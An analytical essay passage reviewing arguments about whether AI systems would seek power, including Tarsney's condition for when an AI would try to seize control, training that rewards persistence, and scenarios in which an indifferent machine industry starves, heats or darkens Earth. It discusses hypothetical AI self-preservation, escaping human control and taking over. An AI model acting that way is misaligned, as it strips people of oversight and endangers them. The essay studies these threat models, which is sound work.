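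His work with Tadepalli relies less on perfect planning and more on developers being able to point the same decision-making procedure at many different goals by changing some setting. Suppose an agent at our fork considers just two of the four final states, chosen at random, and heads for the better one. This agent is far from optimal, but averaged over the 24 arrangements, it still shuts itself down only a quarter of the time.

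This answers the complaint that real systems are imperfect, but it still counts every setting equally. Thorstad illustrates the problem with an everyday example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most rearrangements of the numbers would make him a criminal, yet he is no more likely to commit a crime.

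Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Predicting what real AI will do therefore requires some account of which goals training is likely to produce, which the theorems don't provide.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Suppose we knew nothing about an AI's goals and had to treat them as random. Even then, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks, most of Bostrom's list would not follow. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, begins by separating two claims that Bostrom ran together. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. A rational agent makes roughly this comparison:

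chance of success × gain from having the thing > cost of trying to get it

Even if power would be useful to an AI, acquiring it may not be worthwhile. Gallow's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It could benefit from a better brain and a fleet of trucks, but acquiring them would delay the milk.

To test the rest of the thesis, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns probabilities to all the desires it could have. He represents a desire by assigning a number to each way the world could be. He takes a particular decision and asks which act Sia is likely to choose. If there are n acts and Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing one of them, instrumental rationality favours that act, at least slightly.

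Instrumental rationality can only make some acts more likely. Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one. Sia, the hypothetical superintelligent AI in Gallow's paper, might even want to die.

Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. Only the bias towards preserving desires matches an item on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or acquiring resources.

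The bias against chance shows how small these effects can be. Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain, a different outcome for certain, or a coin toss between two others. If its utility for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, it chooses the coin toss about 29% of the time and each sure outcome about 35% of the time. The average of two random numbers is seldom very high, so the coin toss is less likely to beat both sure outcomes.

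Gallow points out that an agent can gain choices without gaining power in any ordinary sense, so a bias towards having more choices is not necessarily a desire for power, though it sounds closer to one. As Thorstad summarises the argument, getting rid of humans could even reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology with few downsides. He replied that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so they were assuming something about Sia's desires. His reply is only partly convincing. An agent's dislikes depend on its goals, but greater ability saves time and makes failure less likely, which matters to agents with very different goals. For example, Gallow might choose to become a billionaire if it took only an afternoon and carried no risk.

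Gallow's way of drawing desires at random may also leave out what makes real goals dangerous. Long before his paper, Turner accepted that goals drawn evenly over all possible histories of the universe might not lead to power-seeking. But the goals people give to machines tend to have a simple structure in which reward adds up over time and more is better. Making profit or paperclips fits this structure, but people also want plenty of things that don't, such as one quart of milk fetched from the store.

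*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by not drawing goals at random. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, and derives the direction of this effect from premises about what an agent needs to persist. This gives an agent some reason to escape human control, but the paper concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction without the size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". An agent with a very small incentive to disable its off switch might never do so.

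### When is power worth having for almost anyone?

Tarsney defends the idea that power is useful, and his argument doesn't assume a particular kind of world or rewards that add up over time. He compares positions by the sets of lotteries they make available, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. His agents maximise expected utility and have random goals. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

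Suppose one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. It will also accept at least a small risk to get there.

Survival fits this pattern if a living agent can get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Tarsney assumes that it can, but Gallow's Sia might care about the difference between being idle and being dead. Tarsney's assumption looks reasonable for an AI that values things in the outside world, such as paperclips.

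His proofs support the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but in practice gaining one ability often means giving up another. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals. Suppose an agent facing ten possible outcomes must choose between two abilities. A shield would let it rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, while a lever would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leave the other nine at about 8.3% each.

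| Agent | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the lever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the shield, while the hard-to-please one takes the lever. Neither ability is more powerful for every agent, and we can't predict which one an agent will take without knowing something about its goals.

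This problem largely disappears when the prize is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because it includes nearly every shield and every lever. Tarsney thinks most utility maximisers would find it tempting, unless they already had very good prospects or would have to pay too much. If failure is worth 0 to the agent, it should try when:

chance of success > value of its present prospects ÷ value of near-absolute power

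Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.95 to an AI and a failed attempt to seize it is worth 0. If the AI expects only 0.3 from cooperating with people, it should try to seize power whenever its chance of success is above about 32%. If it expects 0.9 from cooperating, it needs a chance of about 95%. An AI that people treat well and help to achieve its goals therefore has much less to gain by rebelling.

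How well the thesis predicts an AI's behaviour therefore depends on the AI's situation. If it has many strong rivals, and even the most powerful can't control everything, Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting what future AI systems will do. A single system far ahead of everyone else would be much more worrying. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

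### Does a flexible mind have a single goal?

All these models assume an agent with a utility function. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that no real intelligence works like that. He starts from how animals make decisions. An animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness usually means poison, without calculating how the berry would affect its chances of having grandchildren. Evolution has given it thousands of such rules, which Heylighen calls "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. These rules act locally, often conflict, and never add up to a single utility score.

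Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs something similar, because it can't consider every consequence of every action. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, and in the real world there is no limit to what might happen next. A paperclip maximiser trying to eliminate every obstacle would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and endless other problems, and for how its solutions affected one another. He calls this the frame problem, and concludes that an AI obsessed with one goal would be too inflexible to exterminate anyone.

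He argues that language models escape the frame problem by learning from human writing which next steps are plausible. That writing contains human values as well as facts, so the models learn both. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production won't suggest using human flesh, however well it knows chemistry. Like Zador and LeCun, he thinks AI has no drive of its own to acquire resources, and he adds that people select it for being useful to them.

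He is probably right that a superintelligence couldn't calculate the best possible plan for the universe. But chess programs pursue a single goal and beat every human player without examining all possible games. An agent also doesn't need a list of every obstacle before it seeks power. People keep savings because they can't foresee what will go wrong, and spare money helps whether the problem is termites or a hurricane. The frame problem may therefore give an agent more reason to gather general-purpose resources.

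An AI's many values protect people only if some of those values concern people. Heylighen points out that competing values hold each other in check, as when someone who loves cake also wants to lose weight. Humans have thousands of such values, yet some people still seek enormous wealth and start wars. An AI that learned a strong aversion to harming people would be safer, but because of that particular value rather than the number of values it had.

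### Training for hard tasks

The best reason to expect AI systems to seek some kinds of power comes from what training rewards, and it doesn't require random goals or a single utility function. In one of two stories that open his dissertation, Turner imagines developers training agents on a wide range of tasks and rewarding them only for completing the tasks. Staying alive, gaining resources and forming alliances with other AIs all help the agents score well, so the agents learn to value these things for their own sake. Turner calls the story "implausibly specific" and offers it only as an illustration.

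Training can lead an AI to seek resources even if nobody wants it to have a survival instinct. Suppose a company trains an agent on software jobs that take many hours. Some versions give up when a password fails or a server goes down, while others save their work, look for another way in and ask for more computing time. If the company scores only finished jobs, training will favour the persistent versions. This can happen even if, as Heylighen says, people select AI for usefulness, because an assistant that finishes the job is more useful than one that gives up.

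This also answers part of Thorstad's complaint about rearranged values. Training doesn't produce random goals, but it may push them in a direction developers didn't intend. How strongly it does so is an empirical question. Developers can also penalise agents for taking access they don't need or continuing after being told to stop. If they do this well, training will favour agents that persist only within limits.

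Persistence in a task is also very different from an open-ended desire for power. An agent that fights to keep its server running until Friday to finish a task may have no interest in the server on Saturday. The argument from training makes it plausible that capable AI systems will overcome obstacles and hold on to useful resources while they work. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to want as much power as they can get, unless developers train them on goals that never end, such as making a company grow.

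### From seeking power to harming people

Thorstad has argued since 2024 that even an AI that seeks power may not seek enough of it to be catastrophic. He points out that he pursues money himself, since he hopes to be paid every month, but that very few people try to rule the world. Anyone who argues that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the theorems fall well short of showing this. Many of them are about avoiding shutdown. That would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try.

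A common reply is that misaligned systems would go that far. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad answers that a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is also misaligned. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that loss.

Thorstad considers some evidence that training can go this badly wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. These were very simple systems, though, and he thinks a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes.

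Thorstad tested this with a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to find that cure. It refused to give anyone tumours, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

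One reply to this kind of evidence, found in Turner's dissertation, is that an AI may know what we want and still not do it. GPT-4o's answer does show that it understood the problem, which makes the crudest version of Russell's story less likely. But to find out what a system would do with real power and a strong incentive, we need to watch what it does as well as ask it.

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza. They all like mushrooms, but they would accept any other topping if one of them asked for it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking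 power disempowers other agents.

If an AI gains the power to keep running whatever people do, they lose the power to shut it down. It also harms them if it takes electricity, land or computers they need. How much harm they suffer depends on what the AI does next. For example, an AI with the goal of saving whales might seize a fishing fleet without killing anyone on shore.

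## How could an AI's use of resources kill people it was not aiming at?

To kill everyone without aiming to, an AI would need an industry large enough to change the whole planet. Seizing a fishing fleet to save whales, for example, would leave nearly everyone alive. People would probably first notice the industry competing with them for land, water and electricity. Pollution would follow, then heat from the machines, and finally a loss of sunlight if the machines put enough collectors around the Sun.

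AI today is nowhere near that size. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. By November 2026 it expected them to use roughly 1,000 in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency puts global electricity demand at 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 33,600 in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres' share would rise from 1.7% to about 3%.

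Much of that power will come from fossil fuels. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres by then, and coal will supply nearly half for AI data centres in China. Even so, the IEA expects data centres to cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035. None of this threatens human survival. Using 1,000 terawatt-hours a year averages 114 gigawatts, and civilisation uses about 20,000 gigawatts.

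### Land, water and electricity

Water shortages would be local at first. Li and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 700,000 litres of fresh water for cooling, less than a third of an Olympic swimming pool. A much larger industry could drain rivers that farmers need, but it could cool its machines with seawater instead.

Land is harder to replace. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for sunlight works out to about 116 watts per square metre, so solar panels that capture a fifth of it supply about 23 watts per square metre. Panels covering 0.9 million square kilometres, or 0.6% of Earth's land, could supply all the energy civilisation uses now. After six doublings of energy use, they would cover nearly 40% of the land, more than all the world's farms and pastures, and after eight they would need more land than Earth has.

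Machines would presumably start with the deserts, as Bardi expects, and they could also use nuclear power or float panels on the sea. But they would also have reason to buy farmland, because solar panels bring in far more revenue per square metre than wheat. A square metre of panel produces about 200 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $8 at 4 cents each, while a square metre of wheat produces about a third of a kilogram of grain, worth less than ten cents. Most farmers don't switch to solar power today because panels are expensive and people need only so much electricity. Automated factories would make panels cheaper, and an industry that could always use more electricity would remove the limit on demand.

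Feeding one person currently takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland. If half of the $8 paid for panels and the rest went to the landowner, renting that much land would cost $8,000 a year, more than most people in the world have to live on. This is how the farms disappear in Critch and Tsimerman's story, without any machine having to attack anyone. But people who owned land, or shares in the machines, could still afford to eat. Such hunger would kill the poor first and might stop well short of extinction.

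### Pollution and changes to the air

Machines don't breathe, so an indifferent AI would limit pollution only where it damaged equipment or interfered with the AI's other goals. Coal is plentiful enough to power a much larger industry, and such an AI wouldn't share the concern for the climate that gives some people reason to leave it in the ground.

Carbon dioxide alone would probably not kill everyone, but industry also leaks the far more potent greenhouse gases that worried the RAND team. Sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical equipment, traps more than 20,000 times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Chipmakers clean their equipment with a related gas. Leaks are small today because these industries are fairly small and governments regulate some of them. An industry hundreds of times larger, with nobody checking for leaks, could accidentally cause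 the warming that the RAND team feared an attacker might cause on purpose.

Running out of oxygen is a much more remote danger, because burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

### Waste heat

Even a perfectly clean industry would warm the planet, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate how long a civilisation could keep growing on one planet before this heat made the planet uninhabitable.

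The argument starts from the balance between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole globe, and Earth reflects about 30% of it. The planet absorbs the other 238 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. Civilisation uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, one six-thousandth of that total.

A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, as with the radiators on an orbital data centre. If machines release extra heat, the surface warms until it radiates that heat away too:

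warming = T₀ × ((1 + q)^(1/4) − 1)

Here T₀ is Earth's present average temperature, 288 K (15°C), and q is the waste heat divided by the sunlight Earth absorbs. If q is 1%, the warming is 288 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1), or about 0.7 degrees. Reaching that level of waste heat would take about 60 times the energy civilisation uses now, or roughly six doublings.

Balbi and Lingam identify three more serious thresholds, at 6, 12 and 42 degrees of warming. Rearranging the formula gives the heat needed to reach each one. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, which doubles it every 35 years.

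| Warming | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7° | 1% | 6 | 210 | Comparable to several decades of recent climate change |
| 6° | 9% | 9 | 315 | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 12° | 18% | 10 | 350 | Large areas too hot for humans |
| 42° | 72% | 12 | 420 | Average of 57°C, and the planet begins to lose its water to space |

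The last people near the poles would probably die between the tenth and twelfth doublings. The formula leaves out feedbacks, which would bring these dates forward. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. The oceans would delay the warming, but only by years or decades.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than nuclear or fossil power because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on a patch of desert that reflects 30. A black panel there turns 20 watts into electricity and absorbs all 100, so the planet gains the 30 watts of heat that the desert would have reflected. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases 60 watts of heat to supply the same 20 watts of electricity.

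Solar panels can also add only a limited amount of heat. If perfectly black panels covered the entire planet, Earth would absorb the 30% of sunlight it now reflects and warm by about 27 degrees, which would be catastrophic. But an all-solar industry would threaten people by taking the land they need to grow food long before it threatened them through heat. A nuclear-powered industry could leave farmland alone and still produce enough heat to kill people.

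Waste heat gives some support to the separate-habitats argument, because an industry can't keep doubling on Earth for long and would eventually have to expand elsewhere. But machines can tolerate more heat than people, so they might not leave until a doubling or two after the planet had become deadly to humans.

### How fast could an automated industry double?

At 2% growth, people would have centuries to deal with waste heat. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks growth could be far faster once AI can do all human work, because factories could then build their own workforce. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that physical output could double roughly every year. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, replacing labor paid at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

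Binder's method uses American government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. A steelworks, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the machinery maker needs steel. He combines these tables with data on the equipment each industry owns to work out how fast the whole system could copy itself. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) adds the obstacles one at a time. The figures below assume that factories run around the clock except during maintenance.

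| Obstacles included | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| None, with free labour | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| Costlier mining, and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 26 months |

These estimates assume no new technology beyond what is needed to replace human labour. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for cheaper equipment and better choices of production method, and his central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

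Growth would start more slowly because today's industries are geared more towards things like restaurant meals than robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, six doublings would take ten years and twelve would take 16, so the centuries in the waste-heat table would shrink to less than two decades. If the later doublings took two years each, twelve would take 26 years.

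Most economists don't expect anything like this. Binder replies that they implicitly assume AI won't automate everything. He argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers.

Physical bottlenecks are a better objection, at least for the early years. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Based on past surges such as wartime mobilisation, Epoch thinks output of established kinds of robot could double every 10 to 16 months. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling every year, but on balance thought they probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth. The IEA already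 reports shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections, even though data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity.

Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that his analyses show such an explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder calculates what an economy could do if it put nearly everything into growth. Human owners might prefer to build houses, and governments might forbid it. An indifferent AI that wanted more of something would have neither reason to slow down, so his figures may fit a machine economy that has escaped human control better than one that still serves people.

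### How a Dyson swarm would dim Earth

Machines that left Earth could still kill everyone on it by blocking the Sun. A Dyson swarm, a hypothetical mass of collectors around the Sun, would capture most of its light. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out one way to build one in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013).

In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, robots start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The robots use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes mirrors that direct sunlight to power stations. More mirrors supply more power, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to turn mined rock into working collectors. They calculated that the robots would take Mercury apart in 31 years and move most of the material in the last four.

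The finished mirrors would have the same total area as a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. If they were spread evenly, Earth would lose roughly the same share of its sunlight as the share of that sphere they covered. For 27 years, people would see no difference in daylight. During the 28th year, Earth would lose a few percent of its sunlight, and over the next three years it would lose nearly all the rest.

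The waste-heat formula also gives the cooling from lost sunlight if q is negative. Losing 8% of sunlight would cool Earth by about 6 degrees before feedbacks, roughly the difference between the present and the last ice age. Ice would then spread and reflect more of the remaining light. With no sunlight, the surface would freeze within months, although the deep oceans would stay liquid for centuries.

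Whether Earth would freeze depends on where the swarm sends the energy it collects. A swarm that uses sunlight has to release it as heat. If its radiators shone in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared, so it might stay warm in the dark. If the machines pointed their radiators away from Earth or beamed the energy out of the solar system, Earth would freeze.

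Plants would die in either case, and the world's grain stores would last well under a year. People with nuclear reactors and indoor farms might survive much longer if nothing else went wrong. The machines could prevent this by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, but they would need a reason to do so.

Building a swarm is far beyond present technology, and robots that can mine a planet without human help don't exist. But the design would take decades rather than millennia to build. It also shows why distance is poor protection, because humans and machines living 90 million kilometres apart could still depend on the same sunlight, even if they never competed for land.

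### An industry with no human customers

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch (2024) put the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at about 15%. He gave 35% to extinction through a sudden loss of control of one of the first few AI systems able to do most human work, and another 50% to extinction through a gradual change in the economy that he calls industrial dehumanisation. He expected most of the danger from industrial dehumanisation to arise between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

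Machines gradually become the main producers and consumers, as in the story he later wrote with Tsimerman. This becomes possible once automated industries can supply each other with everything they need. For example, mines supply factories, which build robots to work the mines. Industries that serve only humans, such as healthcare and farming, shrink because investment earns more elsewhere. People eventually die from pollution, a lack of resources, armed conflict or some mixture.

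Teaching AI to obey would not be enough to prevent this, because the systems might be obeying owners who didn't mind. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the change and to gain power from it, until machines replace them too. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with human extinction for the sake of other goals. He calls this attitude "successionism". It resembles the Cosmist outlook, but he uses the word only for people who foresee human extinction within our lifetimes and accept it.

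His percentages are personal forecasts for which he offers no model, and the colleagues he met are not a random sample. The least convincing part of the scenario is that so few people would decide the matter, since the other 90% or more would start with most of the votes, land and weapons. Critch answers that the minority would grow richer and stronger along the way. Binder describes how this could happen. A state that allowed full automation would soon outproduce one that refused, and a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the output. Governments that no longer needed their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers might also stop listening to them.

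Critch went into healthcare because he wants to protect industries that serve people rather than machines. Such industries would give wealthy companies an interest in keeping people alive. But these industries would still need land and electricity, as well as political protection from a machine economy that might be doubling every year, so the plan works only if people keep enough power to enforce it.

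### Species that humans wiped out by accident

People who fear that AI could drive humans extinct as a side effect often compare it to what humans have done to other species. The Xerces blue, a small butterfly, lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco. People in the city had no need to kill it, but they needed somewhere to live and built over most of the dunes, and the butterfly disappeared in the early 1940s.

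Unlike the Xerces blue, most species have survived. Of roughly 6,000 species of mammal, fewer than 100 are known to have died out since 1500, while human energy use grew enormously. Those that died out tended to live in small areas, often islands, or to depend on one kind of habitat. Humans live on every continent, eat almost anything and number over eight billion, so on this record we look more like the species that survived than like the Xerces blue.

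Large numbers do not always protect a species from extinction. Swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust may have held trillions of insects in the 1870s, but the species had vanished by the early 1900s. The most likely explanation is that between swarms it retreated to a few mountain valleys to breed, and settlers ploughed those valleys to grow crops. Farmers had fought the locust for years with little success, and they apparently exterminated it by accident.

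Humans have no valley like that, but they all share one atmosphere and one Sun. If machines competed with people for land, as humans have mostly done with wildlife, people would probably survive in places the machines had little use for. But heating the planet or blocking sunlight would affect people everywhere. Rats have never had to survive a human-caused change in global temperature on that scale, so their success is weak evidence about whether humans would.

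The comparison also leaves out the help that some animals get. Bison and whooping cranes survive partly because some people went to great trouble to save them. An indifferent AI would make no such effort. On the other hand, people could understand what was happening and organise against it, unlike butterflies whose habitat becomes a building site.

### When would people notice and resist?

The IEA reports that communities are already pushing back against data centres over electricity prices and the environment, although data centres use only about a quarter of one percent of civilisation's energy. Higher food prices and the loss of farmland would be obvious long before waste heat killed anyone. Astronomers would see Mercury being dismantled years before the daylight changed.

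People don't always stop a problem they have noticed. Scientists were warning governments about global warming by the 1980s, and carbon dioxide emissions have risen a great deal since. Binder thinks a ban on automated industry would face similar trouble, because any country that broke it would become vastly richer. But people have mostly put up with carbon emissions because fossil fuels keep them warm, fed and employed. They would turn against an industry much faster if it raised the price of food and offered them nothing.

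Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who predicts accidental extinction to explain why nobody would stop it in time. For waste heat and a Dyson swarm, the explanation must be that people had already lost control of the machines, or that whoever controlled them didn't care, because no government that could switch off the factories would wait for twelve doublings. These physical dangers are therefore reasons to expect that a takeover by indifferent machines would end in extinction, but they are little evidence that a takeover would happen.

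Gradual replacement is the harder case, because each step might look profitable and there may be no single moment when people lose control. The pace of growth would greatly affect how much time people had to respond. If output doubled every 35 years, several generations could debate where to set the limit. If it doubled every year, the industry would grow 16-fold while a parliament spent four years agreeing on a law.

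## If sparing humanity costs almost nothing, would an AI do it?

Machines that surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm could keep Earth alive by leaving a gap for sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky calculated how little sunlight they would lose by doing this and argued that they still wouldn't do it. He was responding to people who want faster AI development, some of whom say, much as Tipler did, that the solar system is too big for a superintelligence to bother with Earth.

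Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had a fortune of about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. The fact that Arnault wouldn't miss $77 doesn't mean he would give it to you.

### What a gap in the swarm would cost

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth has a radius R and blocks a disc of that light with an area of πR², so its share is:

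share of sunlight = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That fraction of $170 billion is $77.

The swarm would get off this cheaply only if it gave up no light except what Earth receives. Collectors in orbit keep crossing the line between Earth and the Sun, so each one would have to turn edge-on at the right moment to let the light through. A simpler swarm could leave a permanent gap all the way round Earth's orbit, as tall as Earth itself. That gap is a band with a length of 2πd and a height of 2R:

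share of sunlight = (2πd × 2R) / 4πd² = R / d

This is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 100,000 times as much as before.

Both calculations treat the Sun as a point of light, but it is over 100 times as wide as Earth. A gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres tall for the whole Sun to be visible from Earth. A band that tall would take up 0.7% of the swarm.

| How the swarm spares Earth | Share of sunlight given up | Same share of $170 billion |
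| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap follows Earth, and no other light is lost | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Permanent gap as tall as Earth | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |
| Permanent gap at Mercury's distance, tall enough to show the whole Sun | 7 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

A superintelligence could probably keep the resources it gave up close to the lowest estimate, for example by putting extra collectors farther out to catch the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth. But the amount depends on the design, and an AI that had already built its swarm without a gap might have to give up more.

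Yudkowsky thinks the AI would refuse even the cheapest version if it had no interest in what the gap was for. He points out that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but that "if he wanted to" does almost all the work in that sentence. Nor would random generosity help much. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible purchases than that. (Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could earn the sunlight through trade, despite the economic principle of comparative advantage.)

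The easygoing AI that some people hope for, which would use a few gigawatts and then stop, would protect Earth only if no greedier AI came after it. Companies have an obvious reason to keep building until they get an AI that works hard. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. In his scenario, OpenAI calls this a failure and builds another AI.

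Like the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, his essay is a reply only to people who rely on the size of the solar system. He adds that if developers could make an AI want humans to live, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so food for eight billion people must supply 800 gigawatts. Growing that food under lamps might take a hundred times as much, which is four times the energy civilisation uses today but only about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output.

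He is right that the size of the solar system matters little if the AI cares a great deal about humans, or not at all. But it could matter a lot if the AI cares only slightly, because then whether it spares them depends on how much it would have to give up.

### How much would an AI gain by killing everyone?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised this point in 2023, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares's essay on why an indifferent AI would destroy humanity. Christiano asked Soares to estimate how much more an AI could get by killing humans, and guessed that the gain was between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a gain, so he thought the real question was whether an AI would have such a preference.

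Christiano thought an AI would mainly lose time by sparing humans. An AI that built its industry as fast as possible would wreck the environment and kill a lot of people. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay it by more like a month than a year. He thought this industrial damage was more important and more plausible than the Dyson swarm, and he considered the energy stored in living things negligible by comparison.

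A month's delay has a price because the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. By one common estimate, each year of waiting loses about one part in five billion of the galaxies that a fast spacecraft could still get to. So for a patient AI that wants to settle as much of the universe as possible:

cost of one month's delay ≈ (1 / 5 billion) × (1 / 12) = 1 / 60 billion

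This falls inside Christiano's range. It also shows how generous even a very stingy AI could afford to be.

People routinely spend larger shares of their resources than this on things they barely care about. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100 and a billionth is $100,000. Humanity spends far more than $100,000 a year on monkeys. Christiano's examples include protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

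Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He expected the deaths to come mostly from causes such as AI systems fighting each other or humans, or an AI in a great hurry. He considered it possible, but less likely, that an AI would care nothing for humans and kill them incidentally for their resources.

### A tiny share can still be a lot of galaxies

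Christiano's argument assumes that an AI with a slight concern for humans would spend a small share of its wealth on them. People's preferences don't always work this way. Someone who enjoys tea a hundredth as much as coffee may drink coffee every day if both are always available, rather than switching to tea one morning in a hundred.

The two cases look like this in numbers. Suppose an AI can reach 20 billion galaxies and that sparing humanity delays it by a month, which costs it a third of a galaxy. Let k be the extra utility it gets if humans survive. One possible AI values every galaxy equally:

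U = number of galaxies + k

This AI spares humanity only if k is more than a third of a galaxy, or over 30 billion stars. It might value our survival as much as a million stars, which sounds like a lot, and still let us die. Another possible AI cares less about each extra galaxy the more it has:

U = ln(number of galaxies) + k

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as its input grows. Losing a third of a galaxy out of 20 billion now lowers the AI's utility by only about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, so it spares humanity if k is larger than that.

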